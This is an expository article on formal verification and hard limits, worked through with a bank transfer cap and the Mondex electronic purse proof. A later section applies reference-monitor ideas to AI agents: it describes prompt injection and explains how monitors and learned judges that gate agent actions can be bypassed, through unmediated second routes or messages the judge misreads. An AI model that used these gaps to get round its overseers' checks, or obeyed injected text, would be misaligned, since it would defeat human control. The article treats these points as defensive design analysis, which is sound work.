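# Secure-by-construction design: hard limits and other properties proved to hold

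## How a transfer cap is specified, enforced and proved

In secure-by-construction design, designers state precisely what a computer system must never do, build a small part of the system to prevent it, and prove that the rule holds in every run their model of the system allows. It is more common to build the system first, then look for weaknesses and fix those found. Engineers have used the proof-based approach mostly where a single failure can do serious damage, such as in electronic cash, the core of operating systems, and programs that hold money on a blockchain. Now that AI models send payments and run commands on people's behalf, researchers are trying to limit them in the same way.

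A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do, which someone can use to check a design or program. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification under stated assumptions. A bank account with a daily transfer cap shows how both work and where they stop working.

Suppose that a customer and a bank have agreed in advance that no more than L = $1,000 may leave an account in a day, and that no channel that sends money can change this figure. This is a hard limit, which stops the action and cannot be overridden by the person or program making the request. A soft limit raises a warning, which the requester can dismiss. Transfer limits are common in banking. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), which deals with instant transfers in euro, provide that customers should be able to set a maximum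 per day or per transaction, and to change or lift it at any time "with immediate effect". This European limit does stop the transfer, but a thief who has taken over the customer's banking session can lift it and then send the money, unless the bank demands further proof of identity.

### From a sentence to a state machine

The rule "No more than $1,000 leaves this account in a day" is too vague to prove. A specification has to settle whether card payments and bank fees count, whether a returned payment frees up room for another, and when a day starts. The simplest way to begin is to describe the account as a state machine, which is a set of possible states and the rules for moving between them.

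The state here is a single number s, the sum the bank has already committed today. (A real program would count in whole cents, so that L is 100,000. The text mostly sticks to dollars.) At the start s = 0. Only two kinds of step exist:

- **A request to transfer a.** If a > 0 and s + a ≤ L, the bank pays a, and s becomes s + a. Otherwise the bank refuses, and s stays as it was.
- **Midnight.** s becomes 0.

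The claim to prove is that 0 ≤ s ≤ L always holds. This is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and after every step the system can take. The usual way to prove an invariant is induction over steps.

At the start s = 0, so 0 ≤ s ≤ L. Now suppose that 0 ≤ s ≤ L holds before some step. If the bank accepts a transfer of a, the new value of s is s + a, which is not negative because s ≥ 0 and a > 0, and is at most L because the bank accepts a transfer only if s + a ≤ L. If the bank refuses, s does not change. If the step is midnight, s returns to 0. There are no other steps, so every step preserves the condition. Since it held at the start, it holds after any number of steps.

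The proof covers runs that no test has tried, because it doesn't depend on which run occurs. An account that receives ten requests in a day, each for a whole number of cents up to $1,000, can receive 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, different sequences of requests. A tester can try a few million of them, but the proof covers them all with three cases. It also holds whether a comes from the owner, a thief or a faulty script, because it assumes nothing about the requester.

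The proof needs the condition a > 0. Without it, a request to transfer −$500 passes the check, since 0 − 500 is below 1,000. However the payment network handles a negative transfer, s falls to −500, and the next request can take $1,500. Someone who tried to write the induction without a > 0 could not prove the lower bound, because nothing rules out s + a < 0. Failed proof attempts often expose bugs in this way.

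The cap is a safety property, meaning that a certain bad thing must never happen, so any violation occurs at a definite point in a run. Here the bad thing is a transfer that takes the day's total above $1,000, and anyone reading the account's history could identify that transfer.

The invariant bounds s, a number in a database, but the customer cares about m, the money that has actually left the account since midnight. The bound on s gives a bound on m only if m = s, which requires the system to count every dollar that leaves exactly once, in the same step in which it leaves. This is true by definition in the state machine, but a program has to be written to ensure it.

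### Five ways to lose more than $1,000

A first attempt at the program would read s from the database, compare s + a with L, pay, and write the new s back. Tested with one request after another, it behaves perfectly. Two simultaneous requests for $600 defeat it:

| Moment | Request A | Request B | Stored s | Money gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads s = 0 | | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | | reads s = 0 | 0 | $0 |
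| 3 | 600 ≤ 1,000, pays | | 0 | $600 |
| 4 | | 600 ≤ 1,000, pays | 0 | $1,200 |
| 5 | writes 600 | | 600 | $1,200 |
| 6 | | writes 600 | 600 | $1,200 |

The invariant on s holds throughout this run, which ends with s = 600, well within bounds, although $1,200 has left the account. Each request consists of three operations (read, check and pay, write), so two requests can interleave in 20 ways. The account stays within its cap only in the two where one request finishes before the other begins, and these are the only two that a tester sending one request at a time will try.

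The fix is to make the check and the update atomic, meaning that no other request can act between them. The program can lock the record while it works, or it can use a conditional write of the form "change s from 0 to 600, provided it is still 0" and pay only if the write succeeds. Request B's write then fails, so the program reads s again, finds 600, and refuses the request. If the bank runs two data centres that cannot consult each other on every transfer, it can give each a counter capped at $500. The total still cannot pass $1,000. As is common with this kind of guarantee, the bank will also refuse some transfers that a single counter would have allowed, such as one for $600.

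A daily cap can also fail when the program has no bug. The customer, or a thief, transfers $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. The program has met its specification on both days, but $2,000 has left the account in two minutes. The fault lies in the specification, which defines "day" in a way the customer never had in mind.

A rolling window fixes this. Let W(t) be the sum of all transfers in the 24 hours up to time t, and let the bank accept a transfer of a at time t only if a > 0 and W(t) + a ≤ L. The transfer at 00:01 then has to wait until 23:59. Under this rule, no 24-hour period contains more than $1,000 of transfers. To see why, take any 24-hour period with at least one transfer, and let t be the time of the last one. The others all fall within the 24 hours before t, so the bank included them in the sum when it checked the last transfer. It accepted that transfer, so the total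 was at most L.

The window uses some extra memory because the bank has to keep a list of recent transfers instead of one number. If every transfer is at least one cent, a $1,000 cap limits the list to 100,000 entries. The window also needs a clock that nobody can set forward.

The same choice appears in recent work on AI agents, programs in which an AI model decides which actions to take. The running example in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) is an assistant that may never transfer more than a cap c to any one recipient within a day, as measured by a trusted clock. The check is spent + v ≤ c, with a separate counter for each pair of recipient and day. This is a good specification, but it permits the midnight trick. It also lets an assistant with a cap of $1,000 per recipient send $10,000 in one day by splitting it equally among ten recipients.

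A lost message can also make the counter s too low. Suppose the program sends $600 to the payment network and adds 600 to s once the network confirms. The network pays, but its confirmation never arrives. After thirty seconds the program times out without changing s and tries again. The retry passes the check because s is still 0, and this time the confirmation arrives. The program then adds 600 to s, even though the payee has received $1,200.

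The bank can prevent this by reserving money before paying it. The state becomes two numbers: c, the sum of confirmed payments, and r, the sum reserved for payments whose outcome is still open. The bank accepts a request only if a > 0 and c + r + a ≤ L, and it adds a to r before it contacts the network. A confirmation moves a from r to c, and a definite failure subtracts a from r. If no reply arrives, c and r stay the same. Money can now leave only after the bank has reserved it, so m ≤ c + r ≤ L at every step, even while a payment's outcome is unknown. In the example, r is 600 after the first attempt, so the bank refuses the retry.

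Something like this is standard in real payments. According to Mondaq's *New EU Regulation Making Euro Instant Payments Available Has Been Published*, as soon as the payer's bank receives an instant payment order, it must check that the funds are available and then reserve or debit the amount. Elvinger Hoss' *New Regulation on Instant Credit Transfers* describes a duty to restore the payer's account to the state it would have been in without the transaction. Under these rules, the bank reserves against the balance rather than a cap, but the order of events is the same.

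Reserving protects the cap but doesn't prevent duplicate payments. If the payment was for $400, the retry passes (400 + 400 ≤ 1,000) and the payee gets the money twice. "The bank carries out no instruction more than once" is a separate safety property that needs its own mechanism. Each instruction needs its own identifier, so that the network can detect the second copy. With a rolling window, a reservation must also stay in the 24-hour sum until its outcome is known, or the money could leave after the bank has stopped counting it.

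Arithmetic is the next weak point. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum value of 2,147,483,647, and on many machines a larger sum wraps around to a large negative number. Suppose s is 60,000 cents and someone requests a transfer of 2,147,483,647 cents, about $21.5 million. The true sum is 2,147,543,647, but the machine computes −2,147,423,649, which is less than 100,000, so the check passes. The proof misses this case because the induction treated s and a as integers of any size, while the program stores them in 32 bits.

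The repair is bounded arithmetic, which keeps every intermediate result within the range the machine can represent. Here it is enough to rewrite the check as a ≤ L − s. This is mathematically equivalent to the original check, but it is safer on the machine because the invariant being proved already guarantees that s lies between 0 and L, so L − s does too and cannot wrap around.

The last and simplest failure is to put all of the above only in the code behind the mobile app, because a thief can then order a transfer by phoning the bank. The European Union regulation lists six channels through which customers can order a transfer: online banking, a mobile application, a cash machine, a self-service terminal, a branch and the phone. If each channel has its own counter, a cap of $1,000 lets $6,000 out. A&O Shearman's *EBA Q&A under PSD2 on settling limits* (2025) reports a question to the European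 Banking Authority about whether a bank may set daily or per-transaction limits for specific channels, such as mobile banking, to reduce fraud. Such a limit may well reduce fraud, but it doesn't cap the total that can leave the account. Neither does the European customer's own limit, which applies only to instant transfers.

The fix is to let only one piece of code move money out of the account, and to have every channel send its requests to that code. Standing orders, corrections by staff and anything else that can debit the account must go through it. This is hard to do in an organisation with decades of software.

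### The reference monitor

Both repairs rely on a single component that owns the counter, checks each request atomically, and receives every request. They do little good if another program can write to s or L directly. Meeting these requirements leads to an old idea in computer security called the reference monitor. This is a small component that checks every security-relevant action before it happens, and the programs it checks can neither bypass nor alter it.

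The term goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing and running their own programs on it. Existing defences mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed that the attacker was already a legitimate user, and concluded that the defence had to sit in whatever controlled the running of programs. Their monitor compares each reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program with a list of what that user may do. They set three requirements for the mechanism that carries this out:

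1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

For the transfer cap, the first requirement means that the app cannot write to s or L, and the second means that every transfer must take the single route. The third is needed because, unless someone can examine the whole check, nobody has grounds for believing that the other two are met.

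The second requirement is called complete mediation, a name Saltzer and Schroeder gave it in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their wording, as reproduced in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, begins "Every access to every object must be checked". In the same passage, they concede that even in systems built with security as a main goal, flaws in design and implementation open paths around the intended checks, and that no complete method yet existed for excluding such flaws from large general-purpose systems.

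Anderson's report describes a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, that did not meet the requirements. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the register's check, so the check did not run on every access. GCOS III did not qualify as a monitor either. With its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely, and a number of teams had already broken into it.

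By the same reasoning, Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards as the check itself. Suppose the bank's nightly job for standing orders debits accounts directly, without going through the monitor. Then the cap and its proof both depend on that job as much as on the monitor.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. For the transfer cap, the trusted computing base contains the few lines of code that check and update s, the database that makes the update atomic, the clock, the operating system, the processor, the compiler, and any tool staff can use to edit the record.

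Careful designers write down what their trusted computing base contains. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The monitor runs each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the results only if the rules permit them. The paper cites Anderson's reference monitor as its framework and lists the trusted computing base: the host operating system's kernel, the layer that traces calls to that kernel, the driver for the disposable file system, the network proxy, the code that works out from the traced calls what a command did, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean 4, the language in which the rules and proofs are written. It excludes attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox from its scope. The proofs cover the rules, but a good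 part of the trusted computing base rests on testing. For the code that interprets the traced calls, Sistla and colleagues relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and looking for wrong results.

### Excluding a class of attacks

A bank that discovers the double $600 transfer could patch the app to disable the "send" button after the first tap. That stops a customer from tapping twice, but not a thief with two phones. If the bank then refuses requests that arrive within a second of each other, the thief could look for a moment when the database is slow. Each patch blocks one instance, and the next attacker only has to find an ordering that nobody has thought of. Making the check and the update atomic removes all 18 bad interleavings at once, along with those of any larger number of requests, because no other request can run between the check and the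 update. The induction covers any attack that consists of sending requests, whatever their amounts and order, so the designers don't need to have anticipated it.

Anderson made the general version of this argument in 1972. So-called tiger teams were then earning their keep by breaking into computer systems to show that it could be done, and none that the panel knew of had ever failed. The panel had doubts about the value of the exercise. If a team finds flaws and the owner repairs them, nobody learns that those were all the flaws. If a team finds nothing, its failure may reflect its own skill, and the state of the system remains unknown. The panel concluded that designers have to build security in from the start, and that there is little chance of adding it to a finished system. (The conclusion may be too strong as a general rule. A bank with an old system can still route every channel through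 a new monitor, if it can find every channel.)

Anderson's alternative is to prove that a model of the system is secure and then show that the implementation corresponds to the model. This correspondence is now usually called refinement, a relation between two models in which the simple one allows everything the detailed one can do. Showing refinement takes most of the work in the Mondex electronic purse proof. For the transfer cap, the state machine is the model, and every fault in the first-draft program, except the one about midnight, let the program do something the state machine does not allow.

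"The cap holds under all conditions" means all conditions in the model. The model of the transfer cap includes only requests and the passing of time, and the proof covers every combination of them. The model leaves out memory chip faults and operators who restore backups. If an operator restores last night's backup at noon, s returns to its value from the night before, even though the morning's money is already gone. After such an event the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the system, so the account can lose more than the cap allows.

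Anderson listed the gaps in the reference monitor concept. It assumes that the system correctly identifies each user, that the building and terminals are guarded, that the communication lines are protected, and that the hardware works. In banking, the assumption about identity matters most, because the monitor cannot distinguish the customer from a thief who has the customer's password. A cap of $1,000 a day would let that thief take $30,000 over thirty days without a single violation. The cap does slow the theft, which gives the customer time to notice it.

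Whether a proof is worth the effort depends on its assumptions. "No attacker will think of sending two requests at once" is a bad assumption because an attacker can make it false at will. "The database executes this update atomically" is much better because it is specific, other people test it every day, and an attacker would have to break the database to make it false. A good design relies on the second kind of assumption instead of the first, and keeps the list of assumptions short enough to check.

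### What a monitor cannot promise

The cap specifies what must not happen. Customers also want some things to happen, above all for their payments to arrive. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why a monitor cannot ensure this.

Schneider considered every mechanism that watches the steps of a running system and stops it when the next step would break the rules. He called this class EM, for execution monitoring. It includes reference monitors, firewalls and most protection in operating systems. Such a mechanism has information about the run so far and the next step, but not about what happens after that or about other runs the system might have produced.

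In general a security policy can be any yes-or-no test on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. A monitor watches one run, so a policy it enforces has to come down to a test on single runs, which every run must pass. Schneider derived two more conditions:

- If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The system might stop at any moment, so a monitor cannot let a bad state of affairs stand in the hope that a later step will put it right.
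- If a run fails the test, some finite beginning of that run already fails. A monitor has to reject a bad run at some point, and it cannot wait for ever to do so.

Policies that meet all of these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

The cap meets the conditions because a violation happens at a particular transfer, and no later step can undo the fact that the total passed $1,000. Schneider also showed how to build the monitor as what he called a security automaton, which runs alongside the system and takes each step the system is about to perform as input. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the monitor intervenes. For the calendar-day cap, the automaton has 100,001 states, one for each possible total in cents from 0 to 100,000, and no transition takes the total above $1,000. Schneider's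 monitors halt the offending program, whereas a bank would only refuse the transfer, but he noted that letting a monitor notify the program and carry on does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every payment the customer orders is eventually made". However long the bank has gone without paying, it may still pay later, so no finite part of the run violates the rule and there is no point at which a monitor could step in. Schneider's example is a seller who must serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can enforce the rule that, after taking the money, the seller does nothing except provide the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing at all. No monitor can enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service.

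A program that refuses every transfer always satisfies 0 ≤ s ≤ L, so a cap can hold in a useless system. Schneider made the same point in general terms: forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so a stricter monitor also enforces the looser policy, and the strictest monitor permits nothing. To rule out such solutions, Ray requires a gate that checks an AI agent's actions to be both sound and transparent. A sound gate lets no bad sequence through, and a transparent gate never blocks or alters a sequence that complied with the policy throughout. The simple cap meets both requirements, while the version with reservations is sound but may not be transparent, because a payment that failed without anyone learning of it stays reserved against the $1,000 limit and can block a legitimate transfer.

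Ray's paper restates Schneider's limit for irreversible actions. His example is the rule that every "pay" is eventually followed by a "confirm". A more powerful monitor, which can hold actions back and release them later, can enforce this rule by buffering the payment until the confirmation comes. A gate that must decide before an irreversible payment cannot enforce the rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and the money cannot be recalled. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have followed the rule.

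A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. The rule that no instant euro payment may take longer than ten seconds is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the eleventh second begins. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. Schneider gives this argument for a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The transfer cap also involves time, but a monitor can enforce it. As time passes, old transfers drop out of the window and the sum falls. Only a new transfer can raise the sum, and the monitor can refuse that transfer.

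Monitors also cannot enforce rules about secrecy directly. Noninterference, the requirement that secret data make no difference to what an outsider can observe, compares one run with others that might have happened. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to the guardrails around AI agents. Schneider pointed out that monitors that claim to stop leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies there are none. His example is a ban on sending any message once the program has read a file. It comes with a warning, which also applies to the transfer cap, that the ban is only as good as its definition of "send". A system may contain many ways to send, some of them buried deep inside it, and designers have to find them all. This is the second-route problem again, and a proof about the automaton will not reveal a missing route, because the automaton never receives that step as input.

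It is still possible to prove that "the payment eventually arrives" by analysing the program's text before it runs. Schneider's limit applies to mechanisms that watch a run, whereas analysis of the text can cover every possible run, including how each one ends. For instance, one could prove that the bank's program keeps retrying until it gets an answer, and that the payment therefore arrives if the network eventually responds. That proof depends heavily on the assumption about the network, which an attacker who can cut the line can make false. Analysis in advance can also replace the monitor. In proof-carrying code, which Schneider discusses, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof once and then runs the program without supervision.

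### When part of the system is learned

Everything in the example so far follows rules that a person wrote. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training instead. The AI agents that now make payments contain both kinds of component, and Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define them as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. These agents are open to prompt injection, an attack that ordinary programs do not face in this form. The attacker places text in data that an AI model reads, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction.

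The proof of the transfer cap still holds if a learned component makes the requests, because the induction assumes nothing about where a comes from. An agent that has fallen for a malicious web page can send a thousand requests in a second and still cannot move more than $1,000, provided it has no other route to the money and cannot change L. This kind of proof is not available when the learned component is part of the check. Ray's example includes a rule that the assistant must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. A short program can look up the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires a judgement about meaning. In Ray's account, only a fallible judge can make that judgement, and it will sometimes pass a message it should have stopped. The rule therefore has no equivalent of the induction step "the bank accepted only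 because s + a ≤ L". Testing can only estimate how often the judge is wrong on messages like those in the test, and an attacker can write a different kind of message.

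## Mondex: an electronic purse proved unable to create money

Mondex was an electronic cash system that Britain's National Westminster Bank (NatWest) began developing in the early 1990s. Customers held money on smartcards, plastic cards with a small computer inside, and a payment moved value directly from one card to another without going through a bank. Mondex therefore had no central point like the bank in the transfer-cap example, which owns the counter and sees every request. Anyone who could raise one card's balance by $10 without lowering another's by the same amount could create money, and NatWest would have had little control over what happened next.

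*The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2007) is a first-hand account by three people who worked on the specification and proof and two who evaluated it. The Mondex card had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory, and its holder could cut the power at any moment by pulling it out of the reader. NatWest's development team, later called platform seven, had already designed a payment protocol for this card when it approached the software company Logica in early 1994. Logica's Susan Stepney and David Cooper wrote the specification and proof in Z, a language built on set theory and logic, with Jim Woodcock of Oxford as consultant.

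### The abstract model

Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000), in *An Electronic Purse*, published a reduced version of this work, leaving out functions that mattered to the business but were peripheral to security. It begins with a model small enough for a client to read. The world is a finite collection of authentic purses. Each purse i has a balance bᵢ and a running total lᵢ of what it has lost in failed payments, both whole numbers that are never negative. When purse p pays an amount v to purse q, four properties must hold (a prime marks the value afterwards):

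- No value is created: Σb′ ≤ Σb.
- All value is accounted for: Σb′ + Σl′ = Σb + Σl.
- Both p and q are authentic purses.
- The payer has sufficient funds: 0 ≤ v ≤ b_p.

A transfer happens in one step and has three possible outcomes. If it succeeds, b_p falls by v and b_q rises by v. If the money is lost, b_p falls by v and l_p rises by v. Otherwise nothing changes. The first two properties follow from adding up the amounts in each case, and the whole argument takes about three pages.

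The specification permits losses because a payment between two cards that can lose power at any time can always go missing on the way. The designers accepted that some payments would fail and required each loss to leave a record so that the bank could refund it.

### From one step to three messages

A real card cannot change another card's balance, so the concrete model replaces the single step with messages. The device that connects the cards first tells each one who the other party is, how much to transfer, and the other card's sequence number, a counter that rises with every transaction. The payer's card checks that it has the funds. Both cards store the details, and then:

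1. The payee's card sends a request.
2. The payer's card compares the request with its stored details, deducts the amount, and sends the payment.
3. The payee's card compares the payment with its own stored details, adds the amount, and sends an acknowledgement.

Stepney and Cooper modelled the channel as a public pool of every message sent so far. Any card may receive any message in the pool at any time, which covers an attacker who records a payment and replays it later. Messages may also vanish from the pool, which covers a bad connection. Attackers can make up start instructions and junk messages, but Stepney and Cooper assumed that they cannot forge requests, payments or acknowledgements.

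The proof has to show that the concrete model refines the abstract one. Suppose A and C are machines that take an input and produce an output at every step. C refines A if the inputs and outputs of every run of C could also have come from a run of A. In Mondex the abstract outputs carry no information, so the proof also needs a rule for reading balances and losses off each model. With these rules, "no value is created" has to be proved only for the simpler abstract model, because refinement ensures that it also holds for the concrete one.

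Woodcock and colleagues point out that refinement does not preserve many of the properties people want from secure systems. Secrecy is the usual example, because a detailed design can leak information through a choice that the abstract model left open. Refinement was enough for Mondex because its properties all concern how a single transfer changes the amounts of money.

### A $10 payment that never arrives

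Suppose the payer's card holds $50 and the payee's card holds $20. The payer's card receives the request, deducts $10, and sends the payment. At that moment someone pulls the payee's card out of the reader, and the payment is lost. The balances are now $40 and $20, so $10 has disappeared from circulation.

Each card still has the payment stored as in progress and aborts it before starting another. A card adds the details of an aborted payment to its exception log if it had requested money and not received it, or had sent money and not received an acknowledgement. In this case both cards write the same entry, with the two names, the amount of $10 and the two sequence numbers. Matching entries mean that the money left one card and never reached the other. The balances of $40 and $20 and the lost $10 again add up to $70.

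A single entry proves nothing, as the other possible interruptions show:

| What goes missing | Payer's card | Payee's card | Payer logs | Payee logs | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | $50 | $20 | no | yes | $0 |
| Payment | $40 | $20 | yes | yes | $10 |
| Acknowledgement | $40 | $30 | yes | no | $0 |

If the bank refunded the payer based only on the payer's log, a customer could block the acknowledgement and collect a refund while the payee kept the $10. The refund would then create $10, even though the cards cannot create money.

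The sequence numbers stop a related fraud, in which an attacker intercepts the payment, lets both cards log the loss, waits for the refund, and then delivers the payment. By then the payee's card has abandoned that transaction. It accepts a payment only if the details match the transaction it is waiting for, and each new transaction has a new sequence number.

The payer's card also deducts the money before sending it, much as the bank in the earlier example reserves money before contacting the network. An interruption can therefore reduce the money in circulation but never increase it.

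### Why the proof needed new rules

To prove refinement, one usually defines which abstract states correspond to which concrete states, and then shows that every concrete step matches an abstract one. The standard rule for Z at the time worked forwards. For any concrete step from c to c′ and any abstract state a corresponding to c, it required an abstract step from a to some a′ corresponding to c′.

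Mondex breaks this rule. Stepney and colleagues matched the abstract transfer to the moment when the payer's card deducts the money, and every other protocol step to "do nothing". The abstract transfer immediately either succeeds or loses the money, but at that moment the $10 in the example is in transit and could still arrive or be lost. A forward proof would have to fix the outcome too early. If it assumed success and the payment was then lost, the abstract model would have no step to take the money back.

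The solution was to work backwards. For every concrete step from c to c′ and every abstract state a′ that corresponds to c′, the backward rule requires an abstract state a that corresponds to c and has an abstract step to a′. While the $10 is in transit, the concrete state corresponds to two abstract states. One has balances of $40 and $30 and no loss, and the other has balances of $40 and $20 and a loss of $10. The proof uses the first as a if the payment arrives and the second if the payee's card aborts the payment.

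Researchers at Oxford already knew the underlying theory, but nobody had worked it out for Z, and some academics had dismissed backward rules as unimportant in practice. The team wrote an 80-page derivation of the new rules and then applied them in more than 200 pages of mathematics, all by hand. They also needed an intermediate model between the abstract model and the model of the cards. The backward rules require facts about all the cards at once, such as that no message in the pool carries a sequence number from the future, but a real card has access only to its own state. So the long backward proof links the abstract model to the intermediate one, and a much easier forward proof links the intermediate model to the model of the cards.

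A failed proof exposed a security flaw in one of the minor protocols. The team used the point where the proof failed to identify an attack and showed it to platform seven, which changed the design. According to the Verified Software Repository's *The Mondex case study*, the independent evaluators also found an assumption that nobody had proved. Woodcock and colleagues report that no errors were found in any part of Mondex that had been treated formally. That is encouraging, but the report comes from people who worked on the project, and undetected errors could remain.

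### The certificate and its date

NatWest's team aimed for Level E6, the highest level of the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), a European standard that graded products from E1 to E6. E6 required a formal model of the security policy, a formal description of the architecture, and a proof that the two correspond, as well as strict development and testing procedures. Nobody had settled whether a proof done by hand was sufficient. The evaluators accepted one, given the tools then available, but expected that later projects might have to use machine-checked proofs.

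Woodcock and colleagues date the certification to 1997 in their introduction and to 1999 in their history of the project. The later date is correct. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Certified Product List* (2000) records certificate P129, at level E6, for August 1999, and Stepney's page at the University of York also gives 1999. The earlier date probably refers to the evaluation, which must have been under way by 1997 because American Banker's *Information security rating program gives top marks to Mondex system* reported that it took more than two years.

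The certificate covers only release 2.0 of the purse, running on version 3 of the Multos card operating system and a Hitachi H8/3112 chip. Multos, which is part of the purse's trusted computing base, received its own E6 certificate in the same month. Changing the configuration meant getting a new certificate. In November 1999 the French authorities certified another version of the purse on a different chip, according to Service Central de la Sécurité des Systèmes d'Information's *Rapport de certification 99/09* (1999). sec-certs' *'Mondex Purse 2' electronic purse version 0203* lists that certificate at EAL1+, just above the lowest level of the newer Common Criteria scale. The British list equates E6 with EAL7, the highest level on that scale.

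### Checking the proof by machine

In 2006 several research groups took the published version of Mondex and tried to redo with software the proofs that the original team had done by hand. Some kept the original models and others rebuilt them to suit newer tools.

Leo Freitas and Woodcock stayed closest to the original, mechanising the whole specification and proof in about eight weeks with Z/Eves, a theorem prover for Z. They found four properties missing from the intermediate model, an undocumented assumption in the backward proof, and problems with inauthentic purses and with sets assumed to be finite. Z/Eves already existed in the 1990s, so the Verified Software Repository concludes that the original team could have mechanised the proof with about 10% more effort. This may be too optimistic, because Woodcock and colleagues recall that the tools were immature and the computers feeble, and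 Freitas and Woodcock had a finished proof to copy.

*Verification of Mondex electronic purses with KIV* describes how Haneberg, Schellhorn and colleagues at the University of Augsburg checked the full case study in about one person-month with their own prover, KIV. They found small errors in the refinement theory and the handwritten proofs. Tahina Ramananandro used Alloy, which searches exhaustively for counterexamples among a small number of objects, here at most eight of each kind. He found an incorrect case split in a proof and a mistake in one of the definitions. He also found that purses could hold details of transactions with inauthentic partners.

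Michael Butler and Divakar Yadav made the proof easier by using smaller steps. They went from the abstract model to the protocol in nine refinements, which produced 703 claims to prove, and their tool proved over 97% of them automatically. The work took about two weeks, most of it spent building the models and finding the invariants that linked them. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) later used Mondex to test whether software could find such invariants by itself.

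The four properties, like the transfer cap, hold even if no card ever pays. A group working with the RAISE method therefore used a model checker, which explores every state of a small model, to confirm that transfers can happen. To make this feasible, they reduced the model to two purses and four sequence numbers.

Most of these findings concern the documents, and the main theorem still holds. But Schellhorn's *ASM Refinement Preserving Invariants* reports that when the Augsburg group built a second proof with a different method, they discovered a weakness in the protocol itself that required a small change. The original theorem didn't rule it out, because a protocol can have a weakness that violates none of the properties its designers chose to prove.

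### What lay outside the proof

The sequence numbers in the model have no maximum, but the card stores them in a fixed number of bytes. If a counter wrapped around, old payment messages could become valid again. Stepney and colleagues argued that the card would wear out first, provided that the counter starts low and rises in small steps. This assumption is good if the numbers are right, since a four-byte counter would last over 11,000 years at a thousand transactions a day. But the model allows a card to raise its counter by any amount, so somebody had to check by other means that the real program raises it slowly.

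The exception log is a weaker point because the model lets it grow without limit, while the card had room for only a few entries. In the published protocol, anyone with a reader can tell a card to expect a payment and then abandon the payment, which adds an entry to the log. When the log is full, the card has to either stop trading or lose a record, and the model describes neither.

To empty a card's log, the bank copies the entries into an archive and sends the card a code computed from them with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The card erases its log only if the code matches its own entries. The proof also assumes that different sets of entries always have different codes, which no real hash function can guarantee. If two sets shared a code, a card could erase the record of a loss that nobody had archived. The evaluators accepted this as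 a practical compromise because such a coincidence is very unlikely. The archive was outside the evaluated product, so the promise that all value is accounted for also depends on bank staff and their procedures.

The proof assumes, without proving, that the cryptography stops anyone from forging a payment message. A criminal who extracted the keys from one chip could send payments backed by no balance, and every genuine card would accept them.

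The proof covered the design but not the program that implemented it. E6 required the architecture to satisfy the security policy, but it allowed the developers to write the program by careful conventional methods. The evaluators called the remaining distance between design and program the "formal design gap". They worried that other companies could exploit it by proving something trivial and leaving everything difficult to the informal part, though they thought Mondex had attempted enough to avoid that charge. A programmer who coded the check on the payment message incorrectly could still have let a replay through without contradicting the proof. Rigorous testing was the main defence against such mistakes.

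The Augsburg group later narrowed the gap. Its *Mondex Verification using KIV* describes a chain of four levels, which adds the cryptographic protocol and then a program in JavaCard, a version of Java for smartcards. But this was a new implementation, and its proof does not cover the program on NatWest's cards. A similar chain for the seL4 operating-system kernel later reached machine code.

### The limits on the cards

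Mondex also had spending limits of a sort, which were separate from the proved properties. *Evaluation of Distributed Intelligence on the Smart Card* (Ezawa, Napiorkowski and Kossarski, 2013), written by Mondex International staff in the late 1990s, describes them. A purse limit capped what a card could hold, at perhaps $1,000 for a consumer. A credit turnover limit capped what a consumer's card could receive from other consumers and from shop refunds. The issuing bank set this limit to suit the customer's normal needs. When a payment exceeded it, the card suspended some or all of its functions.

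These were hard limits, but they are not among the four properties. A balance in the published model can be any natural number. Ezawa and colleagues treat the limits as risk management, meant to detect and contain counterfeit money after security has failed. A counterfeiter can disable the limits on a card he has broken into, but to profit he has to pay honest cards, and their limits still work. With only a purse limit, an accomplice could receive $1,000, spend it, and come back for more. The turnover limit prevents this by counting the money that passes through the card.

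It is uncertain how well these defences would have worked. At the time of the paper, there was no known counterfeiting of electronic cash to learn from, so the company tested them on a simulated economy of banks, shops, consumers and counterfeiters. Its own analysts had to assume how these groups would behave.

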